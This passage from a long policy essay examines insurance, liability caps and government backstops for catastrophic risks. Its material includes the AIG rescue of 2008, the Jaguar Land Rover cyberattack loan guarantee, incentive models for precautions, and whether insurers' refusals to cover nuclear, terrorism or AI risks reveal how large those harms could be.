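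The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended in June 2022 that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security assess whether cyber risk warranted its own federal insurance response. The Treasury finished an initial assessment by March 2024 and decided to explore what form a response might take. As of April 2025, it had not told the GAO when it would finish that work, according to the GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025).

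Congress has also been slow to act. In September 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, argued for a cyber backstop separate from TRIA (Friedman, *House Homeland Security Chair Garbarino identifies need to create federal backstop*, 2025). A year later Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supported renewing TRIA but regarded cyber risk as unfinished business (Recamara, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*, 2026). The Senate's renewal bill, as introduced, did not address cyber risk.

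In Britain, Pool Re's cyber cover is limited to physical damage caused by terrorists. In December 2023, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government and insurers set up a reinsurance scheme for major cyberattacks, like the one for household flood insurance. The government did not adopt the idea, so no such scheme existed when a cyberattack stopped production at the country's largest carmaker.

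### The loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover

Jaguar Land Rover discovered a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and shut down its systems. It produced no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the incident cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers that lost orders although nobody had attacked their own computers.

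A group of criminal hackers claimed responsibility for the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, so the Lloyd's exclusion would probably not have prevented a claim. However, the carmaker reportedly had no cyber insurance, and even a generous policy would not have paid its suppliers directly.

Nearly four weeks after the attack, the government announced that it would guarantee a commercial bank loan of up to £1.5 billion to Jaguar Land Rover through an existing programme for supporting exporters. The company would have five years to repay the loan, and taxpayers would lose money only if it defaulted. The government hoped the loan would help the company keep its suppliers in business, but it gave the suppliers no right to any of the money.

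Unlike a backstop, the guarantee gave companies no reason to improve security beforehand, because they didn't have to meet any conditions until the damage was done. It probably encouraged carelessness less than a grant would have, since Jaguar Land Rover still had to bear its own losses. But other large manufacturers now have some reason to expect similar help, while a small company with the same gap in its insurance has much less.

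## AIG in 2008 and the failure of a private insurer of common risk

Lloyd's excluded state-backed cyberattacks because one attack could produce more claims than its insurers could pay. American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurance organisation, took on this kind of risk in the US mortgage market by selling protection against losses that a nationwide fall in house prices would cause all at once. In September 2008 it could not meet its customers' demands for cash, and the government rescued it.

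### Insurance without reserves

AIG sold this protection through contracts called credit default swaps. Suppose a bank owns a $100 million bond and worries that the borrower will default. The bank pays a seller a regular fee, much like an insurance premium. If the borrower misses a payment and the bond's market value falls to $40 million, the seller owes the bank the $60 million difference.

The buyer of a swap does not have to own the asset it covers, unlike someone who insures a house. An investment fund that owned no mortgages could bet against mortgage bonds by buying protection on them. Federal law barred state insurance regulators from supervising the swaps, so sellers did not have to hold the reserves required of insurers.

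The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of the company's mortgage swaps. It also blamed the lack of regulation. If the states had treated the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate capital and could not have signed contracts that required it to post collateral, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011).

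Customers relied on AIG's reputation instead of reserves. A subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold the swaps, and the parent company guaranteed them. Until March 2005 the parent's credit rating was AAA, the highest possible, which few other financial companies had. That rating let AIG negotiate contracts that required it to hand over little or no cash at the start.

### What AIG sold

At the end of 2007 AIG had $527 billion of these swaps outstanding, as McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, describe.

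| Assets protected | Amount |
|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion |
| Prime residential mortgages | $149 billion |
| Corporate debt and pools of corporate loans | $70 billion |
| Mixed pools, many holding subprime mortgages | $78 billion |

European banks bought most of the protection in the first two rows to reduce the capital that regulators required them to hold. A bank with $1 billion of loans might need $80 million of capital. If it kept the first $80 million of losses and bought AIG's protection on the other $920 million, it could hold much less capital. These swaps totalled $379 billion, but AIG's recorded loss on them in 2008 was only 0.1% of that amount.

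The $78 billion of protection on mixed pools caused most of the damage to AIG. Each pool, known as a multi-sector collateralised debt obligation, held bonds backed by home loans, commercial property loans, credit card debt and similar assets. Investors bought claims on the pool in ranked layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, as in a coverage tower, and AIG protected the highest layer.

If the layers below AIG's could absorb losses of 20% of a pool's value, and lenders recovered half of each defaulted loan, 40% of the loans would have to default before AIG owed anything. AIG considered that almost impossible. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG Financial Products, told investors it was hard to "even see a scenario within any kind of realm or reason" in which the company lost a dollar.

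The variety of the pools gave less protection than it appeared to, because many of the loans depended on US property prices, so their losses were correlated. AIG also had no investments that would offset its losses if house prices fell.

AIG Financial Products decided in December 2005 to stop selling protection on pools with subprime mortgages because lending standards had deteriorated. But it kept the swaps it had already sold and made no serious attempt to hedge them. Some pools then became riskier because their managers could replace repaid loans with ones from 2006 and 2007, which proved especially likely to default.

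A more important flaw was that AIG's model estimated whether defaults would reach AIG's layer, but not how much cash AIG would owe if the market price of that layer fell. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government’s Exit Strategy* (2010), AIG's first loss from an actual default on these swaps was $15 million and came in the last quarter of 2008, after the rescue.

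### How falling prices became demands for cash

Many of the contracts required AIG, as the seller of protection, to post collateral when the protected assets lost value. Collateral is cash that the buyer holds in case the seller cannot pay later, and the buyer returns it if prices recover. If $70 billion of protected assets lose 40% of their value, full collateral is $28 billion. The seller has to find this cash even if every borrower is still paying.

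AIG's contracts often delayed these demands by setting a threshold, a fall in value for which AIG did not have to post collateral. With a threshold of 8%, the same fall would require $22.4 billion in collateral. But the threshold usually depended on AIG's credit rating. If a downgrade removed it, AIG would immediately have to post the remaining $5.6 billion, even if the assets had not fallen further in price.

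Falling mortgage prices caused losses and collateral calls, which weakened AIG and led rating agencies to downgrade it. The downgrades triggered more collateral calls, which weakened the company further.

The first collateral calls came in the summer of 2007. AIG disputed many of them, arguing that thin trading had temporarily lowered prices. The assets traded so rarely that neither side could point to a clear market price, and for a while AIG could negotiate. Negotiating became harder after rating agencies downgraded the pools and banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported large losses on similar ones. AIG recorded an $11.5 billion loss on its swaps for 2007, about twice what AIG Financial Products had earned in total from 1994 to 2006.

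On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and all three major rating agencies downgraded AIG. McDonald and Paulson give the total collateral calls on the mixed pools.

| Date in 2008 | Customers had demanded | AIG had posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
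| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

The French bank Société Générale, whose contracts had an 8% threshold tied to AIG's rating, raised its demand from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion between September 12 and 15.

### The same bet in the life insurance companies

At the same time, AIG's life insurance companies were losing cash through a separate business, securities lending. They lent bonds to banks, usually for a month, and received cash as collateral. AIG could invest the cash and keep part of the earnings, but it had to give the cash back when the bank returned the bond.

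Lenders normally put this money into safe assets they can sell quickly. At the end of 2007, AIG had 65% of it in securities sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults, about twice the share that other lenders had in mortgage-backed and similar securities. It began buying mortgage securities with this cash in late 2005, just as AIG Financial Products was deciding that new subprime loans were too risky to cover.

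State insurance regulators discovered these investments in mid-2007 and pressed AIG to wind down the programme. AIG planned to do so gradually to avoid selling at a loss, but the banks grew more worried about AIG's swaps and asked for their cash back. AIG paid out $5.2 billion on September 15, 2008 alone, and the banks demanded about $24 billion between September 12 and 30.

AIG's life insurers lost about $21 billion on securities lending in 2008. McDonald and Paulson calculate that eight of the eleven largest would have ended the year with negative capital without money from the rescue. But New York's insurance regulators told the Congressional Oversight Panel that AIG's companies had enough assets to survive these losses. Their argument relied partly on assets at the parent company, which also needed money for the swaps.

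These losses weaken the claim that regulating swaps as insurance would have saved AIG. Reserve requirements would probably have made the swaps business much smaller. But AIG's life insurers already had capital requirements and state supervisors, and they still made a very large bet on mortgages.

### The rescue

AIG's estimate of how much money it needed rose almost daily. On Friday, September 12, its chief executive, Robert Willumstad, told Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the company had to raise $20 billion. By Saturday evening the figure was $40 billion. On Monday Geithner asked JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to arrange a private loan of $75 billion, but by early Tuesday the two banks had failed to do so.

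On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and the government also received a claim to 79.9% of the company. The loan was not enough, so the Federal Reserve and the Treasury added loans and investments until their total commitment reached about $182 billion.

AIG's swap customers received full payment. In late 2008 Maiden Lane III, a company the New York Fed had created, bought most of the protected assets from them for about $27 billion, their estimated market value. The customers also kept about $35 billion of collateral that AIG had posted. Together these amounts came to roughly the $62 billion that AIG had promised to protect, and the customers cancelled the swaps in return.

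The rescue provided only part of that $62 billion. AIG had already posted $22.4 billion of collateral, which its customers could have kept if it had gone bankrupt. The customers also gave up assets worth about $27 billion. McDonald and Paulson therefore put the direct benefit to customers at $17.7 billion, the collateral AIG posted after the rescue.

The Congressional Oversight Panel criticised the government for not pressing AIG's customers to accept less than they were owed. Geithner believed that only full payment would stop a panic. The Panel also thought officials should have tried harder to arrange a private rescue, or one combining private and public money, although it admitted that this might have been impossible.

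The direct losses to AIG's customers look bearable. None of the six banks with the largest unpaid collateral calls would have lost more than 8% of its shareholders' equity. But restoring their previous ratio of equity to assets through asset sales would have required them to sell about $312 billion in a collapsing market. Other investors also did not know which banks AIG's failure would hurt, or how badly. These risks are a good argument for keeping AIG out of bankruptcy in the days after Lehman failed, but a weaker one for refusing even to ask its customers for a discount.

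After the final sale of AIG shares in December 2012, the government had recovered its $182.3 billion commitment and gained another $22.7 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* (2012). The Federal Reserve received $17.7 billion of the gain and the Treasury $5.0 billion. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office had expected a loss of $36 billion. The gain does not show that taxpayers got a fair price for the risk in September 2008, when private lenders had refused to take it.

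### Was AIG short of cash or insolvent?

AIG's executives said that the mortgage assets were "money good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full even if nobody wanted to buy them in 2008. If so, AIG was short of cash, and a patient lender could have kept it in business without subsidizing it. If the assets had permanently lost too much value, AIG was insolvent and needed new capital as well.

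There is considerable evidence that AIG was short of cash. McDonald and Paulson estimate that its losses from swaps and securities lending came to about $50 billion by September 16. AIG had $96 billion of equity at the end of 2007, so it may still have been solvent on paper. The New York Fed later sold the mortgage assets it had bought through Maiden Lane III and a similar company, for a total gain of $9.5 billion.

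Write-downs, which record principal that investors will not get back, were also far smaller than the collateral calls. By October 2014, write-downs on the pools AIG had protected had reached $9.9 billion, including some on shares of the pools for which AIG was not responsible. AIG's customers had demanded $33.9 billion in collateral by the day of the rescue.

AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, more than its equity at the start of the year. Some of the loss came after the rescue, and part reflected prices depressed by panic. Even so, the assets were not "money good", meaning certain to be repaid in full. By 2014, 59% of the securities in Maiden Lane III that AIG had protected had suffered write-downs, as had 36% of those its life insurers had bought. More losses were possible because about a third of the principal was still outstanding.

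McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had both liquidity and solvency problems. That seems right for the company as a whole, although the swaps alone look more like a liquidity problem. The government's gain does not prove that AIG was solvent, because the company's recovery depended on public support. In 2010 its credit rating was still five levels higher than it would have been without access to government money.

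### Protection that fails when customers need it

A bank that bought AIG's protection exchanged the risk that mortgages would fail for the risk that AIG would fail. This is a good exchange only if the two are unlikely to happen together.

Suppose a mortgage crash happens once every 50 years on average, and a seller of protection against it goes bankrupt equally often. If the bankruptcy is unrelated to mortgages, the buyer can expect payment in 98% of crashes. If the seller goes bankrupt only because of mortgage crashes, the buyer never gets paid. Both sellers have the same chance of bankruptcy in a given year and might have the same credit rating. Traders call the buyer's exposure to the second seller wrong-way risk.

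A hurricane may produce enormous claims against an ordinary property insurer, but it does not usually reduce the value of the government bonds in which the insurer keeps its reserves. At AIG, the fall in house prices produced demands from swap customers and also reduced the value of its life insurers' investments. McDonald and Paulson calculate that AIG's exposure to real estate, including the swaps, was almost four times its equity, so an average loss of slightly more than a quarter on that exposure would have used up all the equity.

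Collateral protects buyers if the seller fails, but having to post it can also make the seller fail sooner. To post $28 billion in a crash, a seller needs $28 billion in assets that keep their value during one. If investors charge 8% a year to keep that money ready, the seller pays $2.2 billion annually. AIG Financial Products earned $949 million from all its business in 2006. The swaps probably looked profitable because AIG had not paid for the capital that would have made them reliable. Including that cost in the price might have driven most customers away.

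Goldman Sachs, an AIG customer, spent more than $100 million on protection against AIG's default, mainly by buying credit default swaps from other sellers. It has said that, as a result, it had no material direct exposure to AIG. But the protection could pay out in full only if those sellers stayed solvent after AIG collapsed, which would have been less certain if AIG's bankruptcy had spread losses through the banking system.

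Regulators had trouble seeing how much risk AIG had accumulated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that policymakers thought the financial system had diversified its risks when it had concentrated them. Each bank that bought protection could reasonably report that it had reduced its exposure to mortgages. But many of the banks had passed that exposure to AIG, which could pay them all only if they did not all need the money at the same time.

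## How caps and backstops change the incentive to prevent disasters

AIG's shareholders could lose no more than the company was worth, however much protection it had sold. The owners of any company that could cause a disaster have similarly limited losses, which weakens their financial incentive to prevent one. Liability caps and free backstops can weaken that incentive further, but a backstop can strengthen it if its price depends on how careful the company is.

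### A precaution that costs $50 million

Suppose a company runs a plant with a 0.2% annual chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. It can halve that chance by spending $50 million a year. This would cut the expected harm from $200 million a year to $100 million, so society gains twice what the company spends.

If the company has only $10 billion of assets, its owners would lose $10 billion in the accident. Halving the chance of the accident is worth $10 million a year to them, so they have no financial reason to spend $50 million on doing so.

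Shavell analysed this problem in general form in 1986. Let x be the cost of the company's care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the loss, and A the company's assets. Society does best when the company minimises:

x + p(x) × L

The company instead minimises:

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

Here min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. When the assets are smaller than the loss, the company takes too little care, and even less as its assets shrink. In this example, the precaution is worth its cost to the owners only if they have more than $50 billion at stake.

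The owners may also run a plant that society would be better off without. Even with the precaution, the plant costs $150 million a year in care and expected harm. But without the precaution, the owners expect to pay only $20 million a year in damages, so they would run the plant for a profit of $30 million.

A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. Suppose the owners have $30 billion at stake and, without a precaution, expect to pay $60 million a year in damages. Under strict liability, the precaution saves them $30 million a year, which is less than it costs, so they decline it. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, it saves them the full $60 million, so they take it. This works only if courts can identify the precautions a careful company should have taken, which is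 difficult with a new technology.

Bankruptcy can also cost owners the profits they expected to make later. If those profits were worth $45 billion today, the owners of the $10 billion company would have $55 billion at stake and would take the precaution. A struggling company has less future profit to protect. Trout cites studies that found companies with thin margins made less safe products or had more workplace injuries.

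### What compulsory insurance changes

Now suppose the law requires the $10 billion company to buy $60 billion of liability cover, and the insurer charges only the expected cost of claims. The premium is $120 million a year without the precaution and $60 million with it. Taking the precaution saves the company $60 million in premium and reduces its owners' expected loss by about $10 million, so it is now worth its $50 million cost.

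The company would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay at least $60 million a year and a $100 billion accident would still bankrupt it.

If the insurer cannot tell whether the company takes the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the precaution saves the company nothing on the insured $60 billion. But the owners still have almost $10 billion to lose, because the accident would cost far more than the insurance pays. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, points out that paying the premium weakens the incentive to take precautions in such cases, because it leaves the company with fewer assets to lose. Here a year's premium is about 1% of those assets.

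Fixed-price cover for the full $100 billion would be much worse, because the owners would have no financial reason to take care. Fixed-price cover also does more harm to the incentive to prevent smaller accidents. An uninsured company would bear the whole cost of an $8 billion accident, but one with the $60 billion policy would bear only its retention.

Even a fixed premium can discourage dangerous activities. A company that has to pay a premium of $120 million a year to run a plant will close it if the plant earns only $30 million a year.

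The law could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps the owners' money at risk, but in this example the minimum would have to be about $50 billion, which would exclude many companies that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance works better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but that either may work better when they cannot. His other remedies include making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly, and imposing criminal penalties, which can deter managers whose companies have nothing more to lose.

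There is some evidence that financial requirements work. A 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, cited by Trout, examined a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, and environmental outcomes improved. Some of the improvement therefore came from dangerous companies closing rather than from companies taking more care.

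The example's premiums leave out the cost of capital. If investors require 8% a year to keep $60 billion ready, the insurer has to charge another $4.8 billion a year, which is 40 times the expected claims without the precaution. Requiring this much private insurance could therefore close even a safe plant. This is the main economic argument for letting government cover the highest losses.

### Caps and backstops compared

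The effect of a cap or backstop depends on how much the company could have paid without it. The table shows the annual value of the same precaution to the owners of two companies. The cap is $16 billion, and each backstop pays for losses above that amount. The last row assumes a 50% chance that the government will rescue the company and its owners will lose nothing.

| Arrangement | Company with $10 billion | Company with $80 billion |
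|---|---|---|
| No cap or backstop | $10 million | $80 million |
| Liability cap | $10 million | $16 million |
| Free backstop | $10 million | $16 million |
| Backstop with a fixed fee | About $10 million | $16 million |
| Backstop with a fee based on risk | About $94 million | $100 million |
| Implicit backstop | $5 million | $40 million |

The owners take the precaution only if it is worth more than $50 million to them. The cap makes no difference to the smaller company, which could never have paid $16 billion, but it leads the larger one to stop taking the precaution. A cap can therefore weaken incentives most at companies that, like BP, can pay for a very large disaster.

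A free backstop has the same effect on care as a cap, but it is much better for victims because the government would pay at least $84 billion of losses that would go unpaid under the cap.

A fee based on risk gives both companies a reason to take the precaution. The precaution cuts the government's expected cost from $168 million a year to $84 million. If the fee falls by the same amount, even the smaller company saves more than the precaution costs.

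Governments have rarely charged such a fee. The original Price-Anderson scheme based its fee on the reactor's power. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, observes that this could not have encouraged operators to take more care, except by choosing a smaller reactor at the design stage. Governments often regulate safety instead of charging for risk. For example, bank deposit insurance that ignores risk gives banks a reason to make risky loans, which is one argument for requiring them to hold more capital.

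The effect of an implicit backstop depends on whom the government rescues. If it compensates victims but lets the company fail, the owners lose as much as they would without a rescue. Owners can also lose heavily when the government rescues the company itself. AIG's shareholders lost most of their claim on the company when the government took 79.9% of it. But owners who expect to lose less in a rescue have less reason to prevent a disaster.

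Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a catastrophe. If so, the realistic alternative to a formal backstop may be a rescue with no rules set in advance. In the example, replacing an implicit backstop with a free formal one doubles the smaller company's incentive, provided the government actually makes that company bear the first $16 billion of losses. The larger company's incentive falls from $40 million to $16 million.

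### Insurers as private regulators

A fee can depend on care only if someone checks how careful the company is. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes do this better than government agencies or courts. Once an insurer has collected a premium, it gains from every loss it prevents. It can also attract customers by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it, and passing on some of the savings.

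In a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurance premiums to a tax on harm. A regulator has to decide whether every factory should install a safety device, whereas an insurer can offer a discount that reflects the device's expected benefit and let each owner decide.

Insurers may also encourage precautions that help several of their customers at once. Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. A driver has little reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer with many customers in the area gains from it. Insurers have often offered 20% discounts to drivers who install it.

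Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two other law professors, are much more sceptical. Their main objection is that insurance weakens the incentive to prevent losses, and insurers' safety efforts mostly just offset that effect.

The $80 billion company illustrates the objection, because it takes the precaution even without insurance. If it bought full cover at a fixed price, it would stop taking the precaution. Its insurer might then require the precaution as a condition of cover, but the plant would be no safer than it was without insurance. The same requirement would reduce the risk at the $10 billion company, which would not have taken the precaution otherwise. Whether insurance reduces harm therefore depends largely on how weak the company's incentives were before it bought cover.

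Critics also point to insurers that undercharged to win business or failed to cooperate on safety. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds that although each insurer gains in the short term from reducing its customers' risks, insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. This seems less of a worry for catastrophes, which many insurers prefer not to cover.

### What happened in cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Many people in government and industry hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward customers for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security.

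Most cyber insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. They asked about its security in long questionnaires, but the answers could be misleading. A company might truthfully report using multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, but have forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. Insurers that inspected more closely risked losing customers to less demanding competitors.

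Insurers also learned less from claims than they could have. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the lawyers insurers provided after a cyberattack sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use it in court. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Higher premiums helped insurers pay claims, but a company that improved its security might get no discount.

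Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with insurance for many AI risks and favour direct regulation. They are more optimistic about insuring risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may happen often enough for insurers to learn from them.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. He adds that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity, as the fixed premium did in the plant example.

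These are reasonable points, but Trout's evidence is mainly that insurers inspect more and that cyber insurance is profitable. It does not show that insured companies suffer fewer attacks than they would without insurance. His employer also has an interest in the answer, although he completed the research before joining.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2025 framework draws on both sides of the debate. He first asks whether companies would take too little care without insurance. They might do so because they lack the assets to pay damages, expect a government rescue, underestimate rare disasters, or don't want to fund safety research that competitors could copy. Insurance has less to correct when a product harms its own customers, because they can often refuse to buy it. People living near a dangerous plant can't protect themselves that way, so Trout thinks insurance has the most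 potential to make companies more careful when a catastrophe would harm outsiders.

He then asks whether insurers can and will reduce the risk. The evidence that they do is strongest where liability is clear and accidents are frequent. In the 1910s, US states made employers responsible for workplace injuries without proof of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers to their customers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and other changes could explain part of the drop, but Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite direct evidence that basing premiums on an employer's past claims improved safety, especially at larger companies.

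A large employer may have enough injuries each year to show whether it is becoming safer. A plant with a 0.2% annual chance of disaster has no such record, so its insurer would have to judge its safety from inspections, near misses and engineering models.

Insurance without liability probably will not make companies bear the costs they impose, according to comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) that the Institute for Law & AI published but that do not represent the institute's views. For the same reason, a rule that required $60 billion of liability insurance would achieve little if another law capped the company's liability at $16 billion. The insurer would never owe more than $16 billion and would set its premium accordingly.

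There is less evidence about which kind of insurer works best for catastrophes. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, because it could coordinate safety across the industry. He opposes relying on captives, which are not independent enough to check their owners. His main precedent is nuclear power, where safety improved alongside mutual insurance and inspections, but regulators also tightened their rules.

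Trout also argues that insurers can price rare disasters well when they know they are covering them. He reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated once in 20,000. He considers the insurers' estimate accurate to within an order of magnitude. Its accuracy depends heavily on what counts as serious, because US power reactors have since had one partial meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years.

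In *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, Sharkey (2012) expected insurers' influence to vary by type of insurance and market conditions, and noted that some of the article's claims still needed empirical testing. For catastrophes, the policy limit is likely to matter a good deal. An insurer with a $60 billion limit would gain $60 million a year from halving the example plant's risk, enough to pay for a large team of inspectors. With a $500 million limit, it would gain only $500,000 a year. If a government backstop covers everything above that limit, the government has far more reason than the insurer to inspect the plant.

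## What an insurer's refusal reveals about the size of a harm

An insurer with a $500 million limit has little reason to study what an accident could cost above that amount. Yet people often treat a low limit as evidence of how bad an accident could be. In December 2007, for example, a Canadian parliamentary committee was considering a bill to raise the cap on nuclear operators' liability from $75 million to $650 million. Christian Ouellet, a member of Parliament, suggested that companies would put up $650 million but not $1 billion because they thought the nuclear risk was too high. Dave McCauley, a government official, disagreed, saying that insurers had limited capacity and did not want to commit all of it to nuclear power, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #5 for Natural Resources in the 39th Parliament*.

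Greenpeace has made a stronger version of Ouellet's argument, calling nuclear power stations uninsurable because an accident would bankrupt any company that covered them. But Malcolm Wicks, the British energy minister it quotes, said instead that nobody could put a monetary value on the promise to pay. Ulrich Beck's theory of incalculable risks is the best-known academic version of the argument. *Insuring climate change?* (Johnson, 2011) describes uninsurability as that theory's warning signal.

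The argument has four steps:

1. Insurers make money by accepting risks.
2. They study each risk before deciding whether to accept it.
3. They refuse to cover this one without a limit.
4. Its worst case therefore has no practical bound.

An insurer's refusal is appealing as evidence of the size of a harm partly because insurers lose money if they take on too much risk and lose business if they are too cautious. Their judgment might therefore be more reliable than a campaigner's or a manufacturer's.

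### Testing the steps

Insurers can profit from excluding risks as well as from accepting them. Johnson found that concern about climate change could let insurers remove certain risks from all-risk policies and sell cover for them separately. Weak competition may also contribute to refusals. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities* (2000), suggest that insurers who can easily earn a satisfactory profit may prefer a comfortable business to a more profitable one. They cite complaints that this was especially common in nuclear insurance, where insurers cooperate in pools. Sweden's nuclear insurance pool helped fund their work, which makes the criticism more credible.

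Insurers do not always study a risk closely. Before Hurricane Andrew in 1992, underwriters relied heavily on experience, and they widely adopted computer models only after the storm showed that experience was inadequate. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current methods of evaluating AI models were not fit for underwriting, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. An insurer that turns down AI risks may therefore know little more about the worst case than anyone else.

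An insurer's refusal to provide unlimited cover is weak evidence of a harm's size because almost every policy has a limit, including one against an ordinary factory fire. The size of the limit often reflects the law. German reactor operators had cover of up to €2.5 billion and French operators only €91.5 million, according to Atlas Magazine's *Nuclear risks, Munich Re is struggling for an increased commitment* (2013). This 27-fold difference does not measure how much worse a German accident could be. Canada's nuclear insurers told a Senate committee that the old liability limit appeared inadequate.

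Insurers can refuse cover completely even when the possible harm is bounded. According to CSIS, insurers withdrew war-risk liability cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, during the conflict with Iran. The loss of a tanker can be very expensive, but it has a fairly clear upper limit. Insurers withdrew because the chance of a loss had suddenly risen.

### Other explanations

Several ordinary problems can make insurers refuse a risk, and each has a different remedy.

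| Reason for refusal | What might bring cover back |
|---|---|
| Standby capital costs too much | Buyers who will pay more, or a government that takes the highest layer |
| Courts may widen liability years later | A narrower definition of damage and a shorter period for claims |
| Data are missing | A longer record of accidents and near misses |
| The riskiest customers are keenest to buy | Inspections, or a law that makes everyone buy |
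| Insurers or buyers expect the government to pay | A government that charges for its help or can credibly refuse it |
| The harm has no practical bound | Nothing would bring back unlimited cover, but a low limit might make some cover possible |

Radetzki and Radetzki's comparison of industrial and natural disasters helps to separate these explanations. Insurers seldom offered more than $500 million of liability cover against an industrial catastrophe. Yet they had sold enough property insurance to owe $18 billion after Hurricane Andrew, and the bill could have approached $50 billion if the storm had hit Miami. At least ten insurers failed after Andrew and the Northridge earthquake. The industry had therefore been more cautious about the smaller exposure than about the larger one.

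Legal uncertainty explains part of this. A storm damages property that an adjuster can inspect, whereas liability claims may arrive decades later, after courts have changed the rules. Insurers also had more data on hurricanes. Finally, an underwriter who insures a chemical plant can see how large a claim might be, but one who insures a single house may not think about the thousands of other houses in the path of the same storm.

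The hope of government help can reduce the supply of insurance as well as the demand for it. Insurers may gain by holding out until the government agrees to cover the highest layer of losses, but it is hard to tell this tactic from a sincere refusal.

The argument about AI has similar problems. In *The Probability Paradox*, Chen takes insurers' reluctance as a sign of the technology's real risks, but attributes it mainly to the danger that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. This accumulation of claims can make insurers refuse cover even if each claim is modest. Chen also says that AIG sought blanket exclusions, but GMAL reports that AIG has said it is not currently seeking any.

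### False alarms and missed alarms

Some refusals were temporary. American insurers excluded terrorism after September 11 but sold the cover again once the government agreed to cover most of the highest layer of losses. Their deductibles now total tens of billions of dollars, so the lower layers were insurable. The market's recovery does not show that private insurers could cover the losses from the worst possible attack, because they have not been required to do so.

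Early jet airliners are a clearer example of a false alarm. Insurers covered them, but at first charged eight times what later proved sufficient, according to Radetzki and Radetzki. Johnson writes that people considered earthquakes uninsurable at the start of the twentieth century, and that modelling firms now sell models of earthquakes, terrorism and pandemics. Having a model often gives insurers enough confidence to offer some cover, though it does not mean that anyone understands the risk well.

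Nuclear power is a weaker example of a maturing market than it first appears, because private liability cover for a US reactor site has shrunk in real terms. Cover rose from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million today, but $60 million in 1957 was worth nearly $700 million in 2025 prices. The decline may reflect low demand as much as insurers' fears, since the industry pool and the liability cap leave operators little reason to buy more.

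Insurers have also accepted very large risks cheaply. Before 2001, US insurers included terrorism in commercial policies without a separate charge. After the September 11 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, according to Trout. British insurers sold policies with disease clauses that later applied to a national lockdown, and AIG sold mortgage protection when one of its executives could not imagine losing a dollar on it.

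Insurers also failed to foresee the losses from asbestos and toxic waste. They had covered manufacturers at low premiums for decades before courts and legislatures extended liability for old harms, so those premiums were not evidence that asbestos was safe. By 1995, one high estimate put US insurers' outstanding asbestos and environmental liabilities at $272 billion, more than all their capital. A lower estimate, for environmental liabilities alone, was $50 billion to $75 billion.

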